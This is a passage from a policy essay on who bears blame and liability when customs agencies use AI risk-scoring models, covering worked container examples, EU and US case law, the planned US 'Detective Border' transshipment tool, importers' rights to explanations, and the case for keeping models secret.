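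But the idea can excuse too much. Some operators are at fault, as the inspectors in Madagascar's main port were if they cleared undervalued goods for bribes. Elish's cases show that blame can fall this way, but not how often it does. The official inquiry into Australia's Robodebt affair concentrated on ministers and senior officials rather than the staff who sent out the notices.

### Two containers

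Suppose an importer buys 20 tonnes of fresh blueberries at 6 euros a kilo, 120,000 euros in all. The supplier is new, and customs has found cocaine on the same route before, so the model gives the container a risk score of 85%. An officer who has 30 seconds to review the file confirms the flag. The container then waits twelve days for the scanner, which finds only fruit, and by then nobody will buy it. Storage, electricity and disposal cost another 8,000 euros.

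In the same week, a container of floor tiles arrives for a company with an eleven-year clean record. The model scores it at 2%, the set period runs out, and the law treats the container as released. Without the company's knowledge, a gang at the port of loading has hidden 300 kilos of cocaine just inside the container's doors, and the gang breaks into the company's yard to collect it. Police learn of the shipment two months later.

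| Party | What they controlled | To whom they answer | After the blueberries spoil | After the cocaine gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Whether to confirm the flag, within 30 seconds | A supervisor, and possibly a disciplinary body | Has to explain the confirmation, and may face discipline for ignoring an obvious fact | Nothing, having never seen the file |
| Manager who set the threshold | The number of flags, the order of the queue and the random controls | The agency head and internal auditors | Has to justify the queue | Has to justify how little customs checked low-scoring goods |
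| Data team | The variables, the training data, the tests and the error rates it reported | The manager and internal auditors | Has to explain why a new supplier counted for so much | Has to explain what the model could not learn about this lane |
| Vendor | The code, the documentation and the promised performance | The agency, under the contract | Pays the agency only for a breach of contract | The same |
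| Agency head | Whether to use the model, and the staff and rules for reviewing it | The minister, parliament, auditors and the courts | Defends the importer's claim on the agency's behalf | Faces questions in public, but the agency rarely owes damages |
| Importer | The filing, the choice of supplier and the security of its own premises | Customs and its own customers | Bears the loss unless a claim succeeds | Faces an investigation, and probably higher scores afterwards |

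The officer is the easiest person to identify in the blueberry case, but the manager had much more control over what went wrong. If the threshold produced 260 flags a day and the port could examine only 200 containers, the queue would have grown by 60 a day and reached 2,400 containers after 40 days, a twelve-day wait. A manager could have predicted this with a spreadsheet, but an officer looking at one file could not. The manager could also have moved perishable goods to the front. If ten of each day's flagged containers held fresh food, examining them immediately would have used only 5% of the port's daily capacity.

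The officer's share of the blame depends on what the screen showed. If it showed a declaration for fresh blueberries and the officer could have marked the case as urgent but didn't, the officer failed to pay ordinary attention, which requires no understanding of the model. If it showed only a container number and a score, whoever designed the review is at fault.

In the cocaine case, there is no reviewing officer to blame. The manager could fairly say that ten random controls among 10,000 containers would have given this one a one-in-1,000 chance of inspection, so even a sound policy would almost certainly have missed it. But the manager does have to answer for the policy over the year. That means whether customs ever sampled lanes like this one, and what managers did with the results. One miss is little evidence of whether that policy was sound. The model in the earlier example was useful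 even though it missed 20 of 100 loads of contraband.

An oversight body that punishes every missed shipment will also cause more fruit to spoil during inspection holds. A missed load of cocaine makes the news, while a wrongly held container usually matters only to one importer. Managers who expect blame only for misses will lower the threshold for flagging shipments and accept a longer inspection queue. An agency head could counter this by reporting the number of breaches that random checks find among unflagged goods alongside the number of days that innocent importers lose to holds.

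The two importers are in very different positions. The tile company may face a police investigation, and its clean record will probably suffer, but in most legal systems it commits no drug offence unless it knew or had reason to suspect what the container held. According to Mondaq, importers answer to customs under the new Customs Code for duties and for compliance with other rules on their goods. This responsibility makes sense for a toy's safety certificate, which the importer can check, but much less for a bag that somebody else put behind the container doors.

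### Whether officers can carry the blame

The World Customs Organization report on AI adoption describes AI systems as advisory tools and leaves decisions to human officers, "who are accountable under the law". But it also says that liability in AI-driven decisions "remains an open question" and calls for clear legal frameworks. China Customs funded the report, which doesn't bind any member state.

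These two statements can both be true, because accountability and liability are different things. A supervisor can ask an officer to justify a confirmed flag even if no court has decided who pays for the fruit. The weakness is the premise that AI only advises. That is true of Lithuania's DIRVA, where an analyst orders each search, but not of Korean import declarations that clear automatically or European parcels released because time has passed. The formula leaves nobody accountable in the cocaine case, because no officer received any advice.

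Liability is also more settled than the report suggests. In most countries the state is already liable in some form for what its customs service does, and those rules still apply when the service uses software. The unsettled question is what counts as fault when each person did a reasonable job and the model was still wrong. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on civil liability for AI that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

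The report also recommends involving officers because they can provide the rationale for a decision. The same passage describes neural networks as "black boxes" in which people struggle to trace how inputs lead to outputs. An officer can honestly explain, "I confirmed the flag because the score was high and the supplier was new," but not why the score was 85% instead of 40%. If a court or an importer asks why, the agency needs an answer from the data team.

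An officer who can't inspect a model can still reasonably answer for how they used its score if their review was meaningful, with the information, time and freedom to disagree. Critics conclude that officers can't fairly carry any blame for following a model they can't inspect, but the same reasoning would excuse too much in medicine. A doctor may rely on a blood test without understanding the chemistry, and patients can still blame a doctor who ignored the known rate of false positives or treated the wrong person.

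The officer with 30 seconds per file is not in that position, through no personal fault. An agency that uses that officer's confirmation to argue that nobody else is responsible has made the officer a crumple zone. Ignorance can itself be blameworthy, for instance when an officer skips training on error rates. But if the agency never measured its error rates, the officer could not have learned them, and the people who chose not to measure them bear more responsibility.

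### When the recommendation comes from the EU

Another body, the EU Customs Authority, will be based in Lille and will send control recommendations to national authorities. According to Mondaq's summary, the national authorities "retain responsibility for enforcement". The text adopted by the Council of the European Union allows the Commission to carry out the Authority's risk work until 30 June 2028.

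Under the "comply or explain" principle in Recital 50, national customs should either follow a recommendation or give "compelling reasons" for not doing so. The binding text, Article 58(1)(g), requires only "an explanation". Since recitals aren't binding, an officer's plain and honest reason should be enough unless the detailed rules demand more. Those rules don't exist yet. Article 62 requires the Commission to adopt a framework for comply or explain, and how fully officers must justify not following a recommendation will depend largely on what the Commission accepts as an explanation.

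Officers short of time may even choose not to follow recommendations. If unloading and searching a container takes four hours of their time and explaining why they didn't search it takes ten minutes, officers at a busy port will prefer to explain. Article 57 of the Code requires the Authority to take account of trade flows and countries' resources for controls when it issues recommendations. The Authority must also manage the number of recommendations where a customs office lacks the capacity to follow them.

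Fear of blame, however, pushes officers to comply. Suppose the Authority in Lille recommends searching the blueberries, and a local officer knows from a phone call that the supplier is genuine. If the officer declines and police later find cocaine, the explanation for declining is on record under the national authority's name, whereas if the officer complies and the fruit rots, the recommendation is on record as the reason. Declining because no scanner is free is safe, since nobody can blame the officer's judgment for that. Declining because the Authority seems wrong is risky, especially for someone who can't see how it reached its result. The pressure to comply is therefore likely to be greatest where the local officer has information that the central model lacks.

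The Commission could reduce this pressure by requiring the Authority to account for recommendations that officers followed without finding anything. The Data Hub will hold the recommendations, decisions and results needed to do this. If 95% of one type of recommendation lead to nothing, the Authority should have to explain that to the national services that spent time on them.

An importer harmed this way may not know whom to sue. The national authority decided on the search, so the importer would normally go to a national court. Article 263 makes the Authority liable for damage caused by its departments or staff, and the Court of Justice of the European Union decides those claims. In *Kampffmeyer* (1967), German authorities had blocked maize imports and the Commission had wrongly approved the measure. The Court found that the Commission's conduct could make the Community liable, but told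 the importers to pursue their claims against Germany first, so that their combined compensation wouldn't be too high or too low. A blueberry importer could likewise have to pursue the national authority first.

### What the Data Auditor audits

The Code also creates a Data Auditor within the EU Customs Authority, but the role is narrower than the title suggests. Under Article 247, the Data Auditor monitors whether access to the Customs Data Hub is lawful. Candidates need experience in data security, cybersecurity and data protection. The Management Board appoints the Data Auditor, who is a member of the Authority's staff but must act independently and reports to the Board once a year.

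The Data Auditor's checks on access are useful. Criminal gangs want to know which containers customs plans to open, and an official who sells that information can defeat any risk model. If somebody in one country's customs service looks up hundreds of consignments with no connection to their duties, the Data Auditor should notice. But the role covers only lawful access. The article doesn't require the Data Auditor to check whether the risk model is accurate, whether it burdens small traders unfairly, or whether officers have time to review its flags. The Commission will set out the detailed tasks in implementing rules, but those rules shouldn't be able to change the basic role.

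The Commission is mainly responsible for checking the risk analysis itself. Article 61 requires it to evaluate risk management at least once a year, with the Authority and national customs, and to publish the parts that aren't sensitive. The Authority collects and analyses the information for this evaluation, even though the evaluation covers its own risk analysis. An outside body would be better suited to the role. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, can take on part of it, and the Code's preamble already credits the Court with identifying structural problems in how customs manages financial risks. Data protection authorities will supervise the Hub too, but a wrong score for a company's container will seldom involve personal data.

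### Who pays in Europe

In the EU, an innocent importer must pay for the handling and gets no compensation under Article 65 for samples that customs takes lawfully, although customs pays for analysing them. The Code's rules on examination do not compensate the importer for the delay either.

Insurance often doesn't help either. The Institute Cargo Clauses, standard terms that insurers use worldwide, exclude loss caused by delay, even if an insured risk caused it. The importer may need special cover for perishable goods, or a sales contract that shifts the risk to the supplier.

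That leaves a claim against the state. Under EU law, as the Court of Justice set out in *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996), a member state must pay compensation if it broke a rule meant to give rights to individuals and the breach was sufficiently serious and directly caused the loss. The blueberry importer can easily prove the loss. Proving the breach is much harder, because customs may examine any container and a false alarm is not unlawful in itself. The importer would do better to challenge the twelve days in the queue than the flag.

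The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement supports that argument because it requires members to give appropriate priority to perishable goods when scheduling examinations. But EU courts generally don't allow private parties to rely directly on WTO rules, so the importer would need to rely on a similar duty in EU or national law.

*Sofrimport* (1990) shows the difference such a duty makes. A company had a cargo of Chilean apples at sea when the Commission suspended import licences. An existing regulation required the Commission to consider goods already in transit, but the Commission had not done so, and the Court of Justice ordered the Community to compensate the company. A rule in the Code requiring customs to examine perishable goods within, say, 48 hours would give importers a similar duty to rely on.

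National law can be more generous. Lithuania's Civil Code makes the state pay for damage from unlawful acts of public authorities whether or not a particular official was at fault, so an importer there wouldn't need to prove who was careless. Spanish law also covers damage from public services that worked normally, unless the person had a legal duty to bear it. Customs could argue that anyone who imports goods accepts the risk of an examination. An importer could answer that this risk includes a delay of a day or two, but not a twelve-day wait that managers could have prevented.

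The officer will rarely pay damages personally. In *AGM-COS.MET* (2007), about a Finnish official who had publicly criticised the safety of imported vehicle lifts, the Court of Justice held that EU law allows, but does not require, national law to make an official liable alongside the state.

People harmed by a missed shipment have an even weaker claim. If somebody died after taking the cocaine and the family sued customs for letting it in, a court would probably read the rules on customs controls as duties to the public at large. The Court took that view of the EU's banking rules in *Peter Paul* (2004), where depositors who had lost money in a failed bank sued Germany for supervising it badly. It held that the rules gave them no right to effective supervision.

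### Who pays in the United States

American law blocks most claims more directly. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for the negligence of its employees, but it excludes any claim arising from "the detention of any goods" by a customs officer. In *Kosak* (1984), customs seized a man's art collection on suspicion of smuggling. A jury acquitted him, customs returned the collection, and he claimed some pieces had been damaged. The Supreme Court held that the exclusion covered careless handling during a detention as well as the decision to detain.

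In 2000 Congress again allowed some claims by innocent owners whose property the government seizes in order to forfeit it. The owner of blueberries waiting for a scan doesn't qualify, because the government isn't trying to forfeit them. Customs can also settle some claims of up to 50,000 dollars under a separate statute, but not claims about commercial property, so the importer gets nothing under that statute either.

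The exclusion applies to detention by an "officer of customs", so an importer could argue that it doesn't cover a hold that a program ordered and no officer reviewed. The argument is untested, but a court would probably reject it because officers physically keep the container in custody, even if a program selected it.

Importers have also sought compensation under the constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes for public use. In *AmeriSource* (2008), prosecutors held a wholesaler's medicines as evidence against somebody else until the medicines expired. The wholesaler had done nothing wrong, but a federal appeals court refused compensation because it did not consider enforcing the criminal law a taking for public use. Importers whose fruit spoils while the government holds it could face the same reasoning.

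The Federal Tort Claims Act has another exclusion relevant to missed shipments, which protects officials' policy choices. *Varig Airlines* (1984) concerned a fatal fire on an aircraft that federal inspectors had certified under a system of spot checks, without inspecting the part at issue. The Supreme Court held that deciding how to spread limited inspections was a policy choice that courts should not second-guess in a damages claim. Setting a threshold that sends 200 out of 10,000 containers for examination is a very similar choice. The exclusion doesn't protect an employee who disregards a specific mandatory instruction, so if customs rules required a scan and an officer skipped it, a victim's family would have a somewhat better case.

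### What the vendor pays

The blueberry importer has no contract with the company that wrote the model. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it compensates individuals, not companies that lose stock. In practice, the vendor's liability depends on its contract with the agency.

Vendors often limit their liability to the price of the contract. If liability were capped at DIRVA's price of 1.84 million euros, fifteen spoiled loads like the blueberries would use up the cap, assuming that the agency had to compensate the importers and could then prove that the vendor was at fault. Proving fault is difficult if the contract only promises a system that works as specified. A vendor can meet the specification and still supply a model that is usually wrong about new suppliers, because the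 agency never specified how the model should treat them.

An agency could do better by agreeing with the vendor on maximum error rates for particular kinds of cargo, measured on data the vendor hasn't seen. They should also agree in the contract on who is responsible after retraining. If the model is retrained on poor inspection data from customs officers, the vendor will blame the data, while the agency will blame the code. Keeping every version of the model and having a named person approve new ones gives both sides evidence. The EU's model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in 2025, cover records, human oversight and audits, but leave liability to the main contract.

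The new Customs Code includes some of this for the EU Customs Authority. Article 254 requires the Authority's contracts to let the Court of Auditors and the EU's anti-fraud office audit contractors. These audits protect the EU's money, so a contractor could pass one with an inaccurate model. Recital 25 of the preamble is more helpful on quality. It calls for testing, pilot phases and clear acceptance criteria for the Data Hub, but a recital gives the Authority no remedy against a vendor.

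### Agencies that had to answer

Auditors have often examined targeting tools before any court did. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that customs had not submitted its system for selecting sea containers to outside peer review or tested it with staged smuggling attempts. In *CBP Needs to Conduct Regular Assessments of Its Cargo Targeting System* (2012), the GAO was still asking for regular checks of how well the targeting rules worked. In 2015 it reported that officers were not consistently applying and recording the reasons for leaving high-risk shipments unexamined.

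The GAO can't fine anyone or order a change, so the consequences in Bovens's definition depend on Congress. But the GAO's auditors asked about the system as a whole, which an importer suing over one container could not have done. They could also examine its workings, which customs keeps secret from smugglers.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had far heavier consequences. The tax administration, which then included customs, used a risk model to choose which benefit applications to check, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Thousands of families had to repay money that they often didn't owe. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state promised wronged parents at least 30,000 euros each. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for unlawful and discriminatory use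 of nationality data. The model was only one cause of the harm, much of which came from harsh recovery rules. The fine also depended on personal data, so the authority could not have imposed it for a similar model that singled out a company's container.

The most expensive example of missed shipments comes from the United Kingdom, which flagged too few. From 2011 to 2017, importers brought large quantities of clothing and shoes from China into the EU through the UK, declared at implausibly low prices. The EU's anti-fraud office had calculated average prices for such goods and urged member states to use them as risk thresholds, but for years the British authorities didn't. They mostly released the goods and tried to recover the duty later from companies that had little money or had disappeared.

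The Commission sued, and in March 2022 the Court of Justice held in *Commission v United Kingdom* that the United Kingdom had failed in its duty to protect the EU's revenue, although it rejected part of the Commission's calculation. The United Kingdom later paid the EU more than two billion euros. The Court asked whether the controls as a whole were effective against a fraud the authorities knew about, and did not need to decide which officer should have stopped which container. Effectiveness of the controls as a whole is also the fairest standard for judging a model that misses some shipments however well people run it.

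## What an importer can be told and can challenge

A court can judge a customs service's controls over several years, but an importer with one container at the port needs to know why customs stopped it and what the case against it is. Suppose a company in Ohio imports wooden kitchen cabinets and declares them as made in Vietnam. US duties on Chinese cabinets are far higher. CBP's model gives the shipment a score of 92%, and an officer opens the container and finds Chinese labels under some of the "Made in Vietnam" ones.

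If the importer asks why this happened, there are three true answers. The model scored the shipment highly because the supplier was new and its factory seemed to export more cabinets than it could make. The officer examined the container because it ranked 140th and the port could examine 200 that day. The evidence of a false origin is the Chinese labels and any records showing who built the cabinets.

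One answer can be wrong without affecting the others. Even if the model used an old estimate of the factory's capacity, the labels are as strong as evidence as they would be if customs had picked the container at random. The cabinets may still be Vietnamese even if every fact behind the score is correct, because many honest importers buy from new suppliers with busy factories.

What an importer needs to know depends on its complaint. An importer contesting a bill for extra duty needs the evidence behind the bill. One trying to show that customs singles out goods from one country needs the reasons for selecting many shipments. One whose containers customs keeps opening without finding anything needs the reasons for the model's score, since the model may be confusing the importer with a firm of a similar name. American and European law give importers fairly good access to the evidence once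 customs makes a formal decision, but very little access to the reasons for selections or scores.

### Whether a score can prove a breach

A score can justify opening a container, but it is much harder to defend as proof of a violation, even if the model is very accurate.

In 1977, the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described the difficulty of treating a probability as proof. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, and the organisers know that only 499 of them paid. Any one spectator probably got in without paying, yet it seems wrong to make that spectator pay damages on that probability alone. Now suppose 95 of every 100 cabinet shipments on a route have a false origin, and a well-calibrated model scores each shipment at 95%. If customs treated that score as proof, it would penalise all 100 importers. The five honest ones would have nothing to rebut, because the case would include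 no evidence about their own cabinets.

Courts already accept some mistakes, and an eyewitness may well be wrong more than 5% of the time, but the importer can question an eyewitness about the light or the distance. Another argument, which David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher developed in 2012, concerns incentives. If customs penalises everyone on a route, an importer there gains nothing by being honest, so the penalties no longer deter fraud.

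Evidence against a shipment, whether from a machine or a witness, has to be about the goods in that shipment. The machines the law already relies on for proof, such as speed cameras and laboratory tests, measure the thing in dispute, and someone can repeat the measurement or check the instrument. A laboratory that compares isotopes in a cotton shirt with those in cotton from known regions is testing that shirt. An X-ray tool that marks a dense block at least describes the container in question, and an officer can open it and look. A score based on the route, the supplier and past cases describes other shipments, so the law's acceptance of those machines is not a reason to accept the score as proof.

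A risk score can decide a case even if no one treats it as proof. Customs can use the score to justify a demand for documents, then rule against an importer that can't produce them. This is reasonable if customs asks for something specific that the importer can find out, such as which factory made the goods, but not if it only asks the importer to prove that nothing is wrong. A small firm that bought through an agent may have no production records, so customs could rule against it without any evidence of a violation beyond the model's score.

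### What Detective Border is

The United States is building a tool that makes this problem worse. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), published on 13 August, describes an "AI-enabled Detective Border" that would look for illegal transshipment, the practice of sending goods through a lower-tariff country and falsely declaring them as made there. The system would combine shipment data, routes, product codes, company ownership, factory capacity and cargo images, and direct CBP officers to the most likely offenders. According to the report, the system's algorithms reveal "inconsistencies that no human could catch at scale".

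Accounts differ on whether the tool exists yet. In June, the White House trade adviser Peter Navarro wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that CBP was rapidly deploying it. Exiger's *White House Transshipment Report* (2026) states that CBP "has deployed" it, but Exiger sells transshipment software to CBP and has an interest in saying so. The White House report, which comes from Navarro's office, describes the system as "being developed", although one chapter describes it in the present tense. *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (Curtis, 2026) also reports that the administration is developing it, as do briefings from the law firms Cooley (*White House Steps Up Trade Fraud Enforcement With AI*) and Husch Blackwell (on International Trade Insights).

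The White House report is the best evidence because it is the most detailed official account, and the White House had every reason to announce a finished system. As of August 2026, then, the combined platform was in development, but CBP already used some of its parts. The report says that CBP uses AI for targeting, anomaly detection and cargo scanning. In January, senior CBP official Diane Sabatino told Congress that AI helps automate the analysis of scanned images, according to FedScoop's *CBP advancing use of scanning tech as ICE pulls some staffers away*. An importer stopped today may therefore have been flagged by AI, though probably not by the full system described in the report.

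The tool is easy to confuse with Executive Order 14411, which President Trump signed on 3 June 2026 to strengthen customs enforcement. The text in the Federal Register (2026) mentions neither Detective Border nor AI. It gives the Department of Homeland Security instructions that would supply such a tool with more data and make its findings more costly for importers:

- Importers must disclose their owners, business affiliations and expected import volumes, and give more detail on how and where their goods were made.
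- The department must give priority to forced labour, misclassification, undervaluation and illegal transshipment.
- When CBP reduces a penalty, it must normally keep at least 50% of the amount first assessed, and repeat offenders get no reduction.
- Importers must stay in "good standing", which CBP defines largely by their compliance history. Those that lose it can't import.

Most of this needs new regulations before it takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *New Executive Order Strengthening Customs Enforcement* (2026). The National Law Review's *U.S. Customs Issues Interim Final Rule Updating Requirements for Importers of Record* reports that CBP issued one such regulation on 6 November, a rule on foreign importers that takes effect on 5 January 2027.

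A wrong finding could do the most damage under the good-standing rule. The order gives importers no procedure for contesting a loss of good standing and creates no enforceable rights for them, although general administrative law still applies. Its example of an importer that would lose good standing is one that CBP has found to have illegally imported drugs. Unless CBP makes an exception for innocent firms, a company could lose its whole business because a gang used its container without its knowledge.

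### Checking what no human could catch

Officers may be able to verify an inconsistency, and importers to rebut it, even if no person could have found it without software. Nobody can compare millions of filings with the output of every factory that supplies them, but once software has flagged one factory, an officer can often check that factory by ordinary means.

This isn't true of every finding. The White House lists four methods that the platform will combine but doesn't explain them in detail. They would probably work roughly like this for the cabinets.

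| Method | What it might report | How an officer could check it | How the importer could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity validation | The factory exports 3,500 cabinets a month but has machines for 2,000 | Visit the factory and read its production records | Payroll and electricity bills that show a second shift |
| Link analysis | The factory's owner also owns a Chinese cabinet maker | Look up the company registers | Proof that the owner sold the Chinese firm, or that the Vietnamese one does its own work |
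| Mirrored-flow verification | China's figures for cabinet exports to Vietnam don't match Vietnam's import figures | Not for one shipment, because the figures are national totals | Only by proving where its own cabinets were made |
| Anomaly detection | The filing is unusual for this kind of product | Only if the tool shows what is unusual | Only if customs passes that on |

The capacity finding is a claim about a named factory, so the officer can state it and the importer can challenge it by showing that the estimate is out of date. Neither side can argue about the anomaly score unless someone can trace it to a fact. If nobody can, the officer should treat the score as a reason to look at the goods or ask for records, and drop it if the records are in order.

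Confirmed facts may not settle a product's legal origin. The general American test is whether work in a country turned the materials into a new article with a different name, character or use. The tool might correctly establish that the cabinet doors came from China and that workers in Vietnam assembled and painted them. Whether that work makes the cabinets Vietnamese is a legal judgment, and for anti-dumping duties it can also depend on how the Commerce Department defined the goods covered.

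Nobody knows how much transshipment there is. The five estimates in the White House report range from $40 billion to $303 billion a year, partly because they are based on different definitions. According to the report, some of the shift in trade since 2018 reflects legitimate changes in production. If experts can't agree on which trade is illegal, a model trained on their labels will reflect that disagreement.

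Checking also takes people. CBP announced that investigators in its duty-evasion programme had issued 14 determinations in 2026 and travelled to Mexico, Thailand, India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom to inspect factories. They found more than a billion dollars in unpaid duties. If Detective Border named 1,000 suspicious factories and investigators could visit 50 a year, customs would still have 950 left to check after the first year. Officers would then be tempted to put the burden of proof on importers. Exiger itself advises using the White House's list of risky countries to set priorities for review, not to decide whether a particular shipment is illegal.

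### The American route

Under American law, an importer first gets real information when customs detains its goods and must send a notice within five working days. Section 1499 requires the notice to give the specific reason for the detention, its likely length, the tests or inquiries customs plans, and the information from the importer that would speed things up. "Suspected Chinese origin, because the named factory appears to lack capacity" would be a better reason than "Selected by risk system" because it would tell the importer which records to send.

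The importer can also ask for the results of any tests on the goods, in enough detail to repeat the tests. But customs doesn't have to describe proprietary methods or those it developed for enforcement. A risk score probably isn't a test "on the merchandise", since the model analyses records. An AI reading of an X-ray image is more likely to count as one, but the exception would probably cover the software.

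Once the 30-day limit for a decision has passed, the importer can file a protest, a formal objection to the exclusion of its goods. If customs doesn't rule on the protest within another 30 days, the law treats it as denied, and the importer can go to the Court of International Trade. An importer that files on the first possible day gets to court about 60 days after presenting the goods, by which time fresh fruit would have spoiled. Durable goods such as cabinets can be held that long, but the delay costs the importer money.

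Many disputes start after release, when the importer may have sold the goods. The White House reports that shipments with discrepancies found after release rose from 93,744 in a 526-day period before President Trump's second inauguration to 323,677 in a period of the same length after it. The amounts CBP assessed on them rose from $9.6 billion to $25.8 billion. In these cases, CBP typically sends a request for information and then a notice that it intends to raise the duty. The importer has 180 days to protest after CBP sets the final bill. CBP may take up to two years to answer, but the importer can ask for faster treatment, in which case the protest counts as denied if CBP does not answer within 30 days.

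An importer must pay a duty bill before challenging it in court. If the cabinets were worth 200,000 dollars and the extra duty is 100%, a small company has to find another 200,000 dollars before a judge will hear the case. The law then presumes that customs' decision was correct, and the importer has to prove otherwise. If customs changed the origin mainly because of a model's output, this presumption would give that output more weight than is justified. The importer can still win with good production records, but showing that customs can't explain the score isn't enough.

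Before CBP claims a penalty for a false declaration, however, it must send the importer a notice that discloses all the material facts establishing the alleged violation. A score is a prediction, so it would be hard to present as one of those facts. If the importer refuses to pay, the government has to sue, and the court considers everything afresh, including the amount. The 50% floor in the June order therefore restricts what CBP can settle for but not what the court can decide. It mainly affects importers that can't afford a trial. If CBP assesses $400,000, such an importer can no longer expect to settle for less than $200,000, even if CBP's case is weak.

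### Withheld evidence and reversed burdens

The strongest American precedent on secret evidence involves Royal Brush, a pencil importer. A competitor alleged that Royal Brush was declaring Chinese pencils as Philippine to avoid anti-dumping duties. CBP investigated under the Enforce and Protect Act and concluded that Royal Brush had evaded the duties. The agency relied partly on confidential information about the Philippine factory, including its production, and gave Royal Brush only a version with the key parts blacked out.

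In *Royal Brush v. United States* (2023), the federal appeals court that reviews customs cases held that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, by withholding evidence it used against an importer in a duty-evasion case. An importer has a right to see and answer such evidence. The government argued that Congress had not authorised CBP to share confidential business information under a protective order, which limits who may see it. The court replied that the lack of a statute could not excuse a breach of the Constitution. In 2024 CBP changed its rules so that importers' lawyers can see confidential evidence under such orders.

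The case fits Detective Border closely, because capacity validation tries to answer the same question of whether a factory could have made the goods. If CBP used the tool's estimate as evidence of evasion, the importer could argue that it must see the estimate and the data behind it. CBP could avoid this by using the tool only to decide where to send investigators and then relying on what they found. It would be sensible to let CBP keep the model secret as long as it proved evasion without it.

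*Royal Brush* offers little to an importer whose container customs only held or searched, because it concerns a formal finding of evasion. The protective order also keeps the evidence from the importer, since only the lawyer may see it. If the estimate of 2,000 cabinets a month leaves out a second shift, the importer's buyer, who has visited the factory, is most likely to notice, but the lawyer can't show the buyer the figure.

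The Act requires stronger evidence at each stage of a case. CBP opens an investigation if the information reasonably suggests evasion. Within 90 days, it can impose interim measures, such as cash deposits, on reasonable suspicion. A final finding requires substantial evidence. A well-tested model score might justify opening the investigation and perhaps contribute to the reasonable suspicion. But CBP may draw adverse inferences against a party that doesn't cooperate to the best of its ability, so an importer that ignores a question prompted by the model can lose without CBP having to defend the model.

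Rules on forced labour go furthest in reversing the burden of proof. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, customs presumes that goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by companies on a government list, involve forced labour and may not enter. To overcome the presumption, an importer must answer all of customs' questions and show by "clear and convincing" evidence that forced labour played no part. Congress had a good reason for this, since independent inspectors can hardly work in Xinjiang and customs could therefore almost never prove a case there in the ordinary way.

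The presumption applies to goods made in Xinjiang, and the Act does not mention goods that a model rates as likely to have been made there. Suppose link analysis gives a 70% chance that a shirt contains Xinjiang cotton. The importer can argue that the shirt falls outside the Act, using records that trace the cotton from farm to factory. This is far more practical than proving how people were treated on a farm nobody can visit. But if customs won't say which supplier raised the suspicion, the importer has to document every spinner and weaver in the chain. Naming the supplier would greatly reduce that work, though it would also show a dishonest importer which supplier to hide next time.

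### The European route

In the EU, the importer's main protection is the right to be heard before an adverse customs decision. The new Customs Code, as the Council of the European Union adopted it, has ten exceptions to this right, some of which closely fit algorithmic targeting. There are exceptions for fraud investigations, threats to safety, and cases where customs instructs a carrier abroad not to load the goods. Another, which the 2013 Code doesn't list, applies where the "nature or the level" of a threat to the EU's or a member state's financial interests requires it.

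The more convincing reading limits this last exception to urgent cases, such as a shell company about to disappear without paying. The words "so requires" suggest that customs must show why it couldn't wait for a reply. A broader reading could remove most of the right to be heard, because every undervalued parcel threatens public revenue, and the right would mean little in a customs code if it disappeared whenever duty was at stake.

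In *Kamino* (2014), the Court of Justice held that when an importer is wrongly denied a hearing, a court should annul the decision only if a hearing might have changed the outcome. That is hard to show for an importer that doesn't know what customs relied on, but two later judgments on VAT help. In *Ispas* (2017), the Court held that people must be able to see, on request, the documents the authority considered, unless a public interest justifies withholding them. In *Glencore Agriculture Hungary* (2019), it applied this to evidence from investigations of other companies. So if customs refuses one importer's toys because of what it found in another's, the first importer should be able to see those findings.

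Customs can normally enforce an adverse decision from the day it is adopted, so the importer may have to pay, or do without the goods, during an appeal. If customs gives "high risk" as its only ground for a refusal, the importer has a strong argument that customs has given no ground at all.

Recital 58 of the new Code makes a partial exception to the rule that evidence has to be about the goods in question. If customs establishes that an online seller has repeatedly and systematically broken the rules, that finding should count as evidence against all the seller's goods for at least six months. Unlike a score, the finding rests on breaches that customs has established, and the seller can contest it. But a seller that has since changed its supplier could lose six months of lawful sales.

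### What a court may require in an explanation

People whose data a model has used may have a right to more information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result, but it refused to give details, citing trade secrets.

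The Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles a person in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the software actually applied to their data. A formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't understand either. It might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two interests. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access in cases involving trade secrets.

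In customs, the judgment helps importers only where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, which excludes companies. The AI Act's separate right to an explanation rarely helps either, because most cargo models aren't high-risk. Recital 45 of the new Code also allows restrictions on the GDPR right for risk analysis and controls. Authorities should justify each restriction and keep it only as long as necessary.

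The time limit is easy to apply to a single shipment. Once customs has opened the parcel, telling the buyer that the declared price attracted attention can't spoil the search. But customs could reply that the model is still in use and that revealing the reason would help the next smuggler. If this reply were always good enough, customs could withhold the reason for as long as it used the model, which is hard to reconcile with a time limit.

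The type of explanation the Court suggested is also the most dangerous for customs. Suppose customs tells a trader that its shoes would not have been flagged at a declared price of 9 euros instead of 4. Both an honest trader and a fraudster would learn from this that the price triggered the flag. The honest trader can send the invoice that proves the price was 4 euros, but the fraudster now knows to declare 9.

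### What secrecy protects

Customs has a strong case for keeping some things secret. A smuggler with a copy of the model and its threshold could try thousands of versions of a declaration in an afternoon and file the one with the lowest score. Even without the model, a smuggler who knew which lane customs planned to check next week could avoid it. Secrecy also protects informants and other firms' confidential data.

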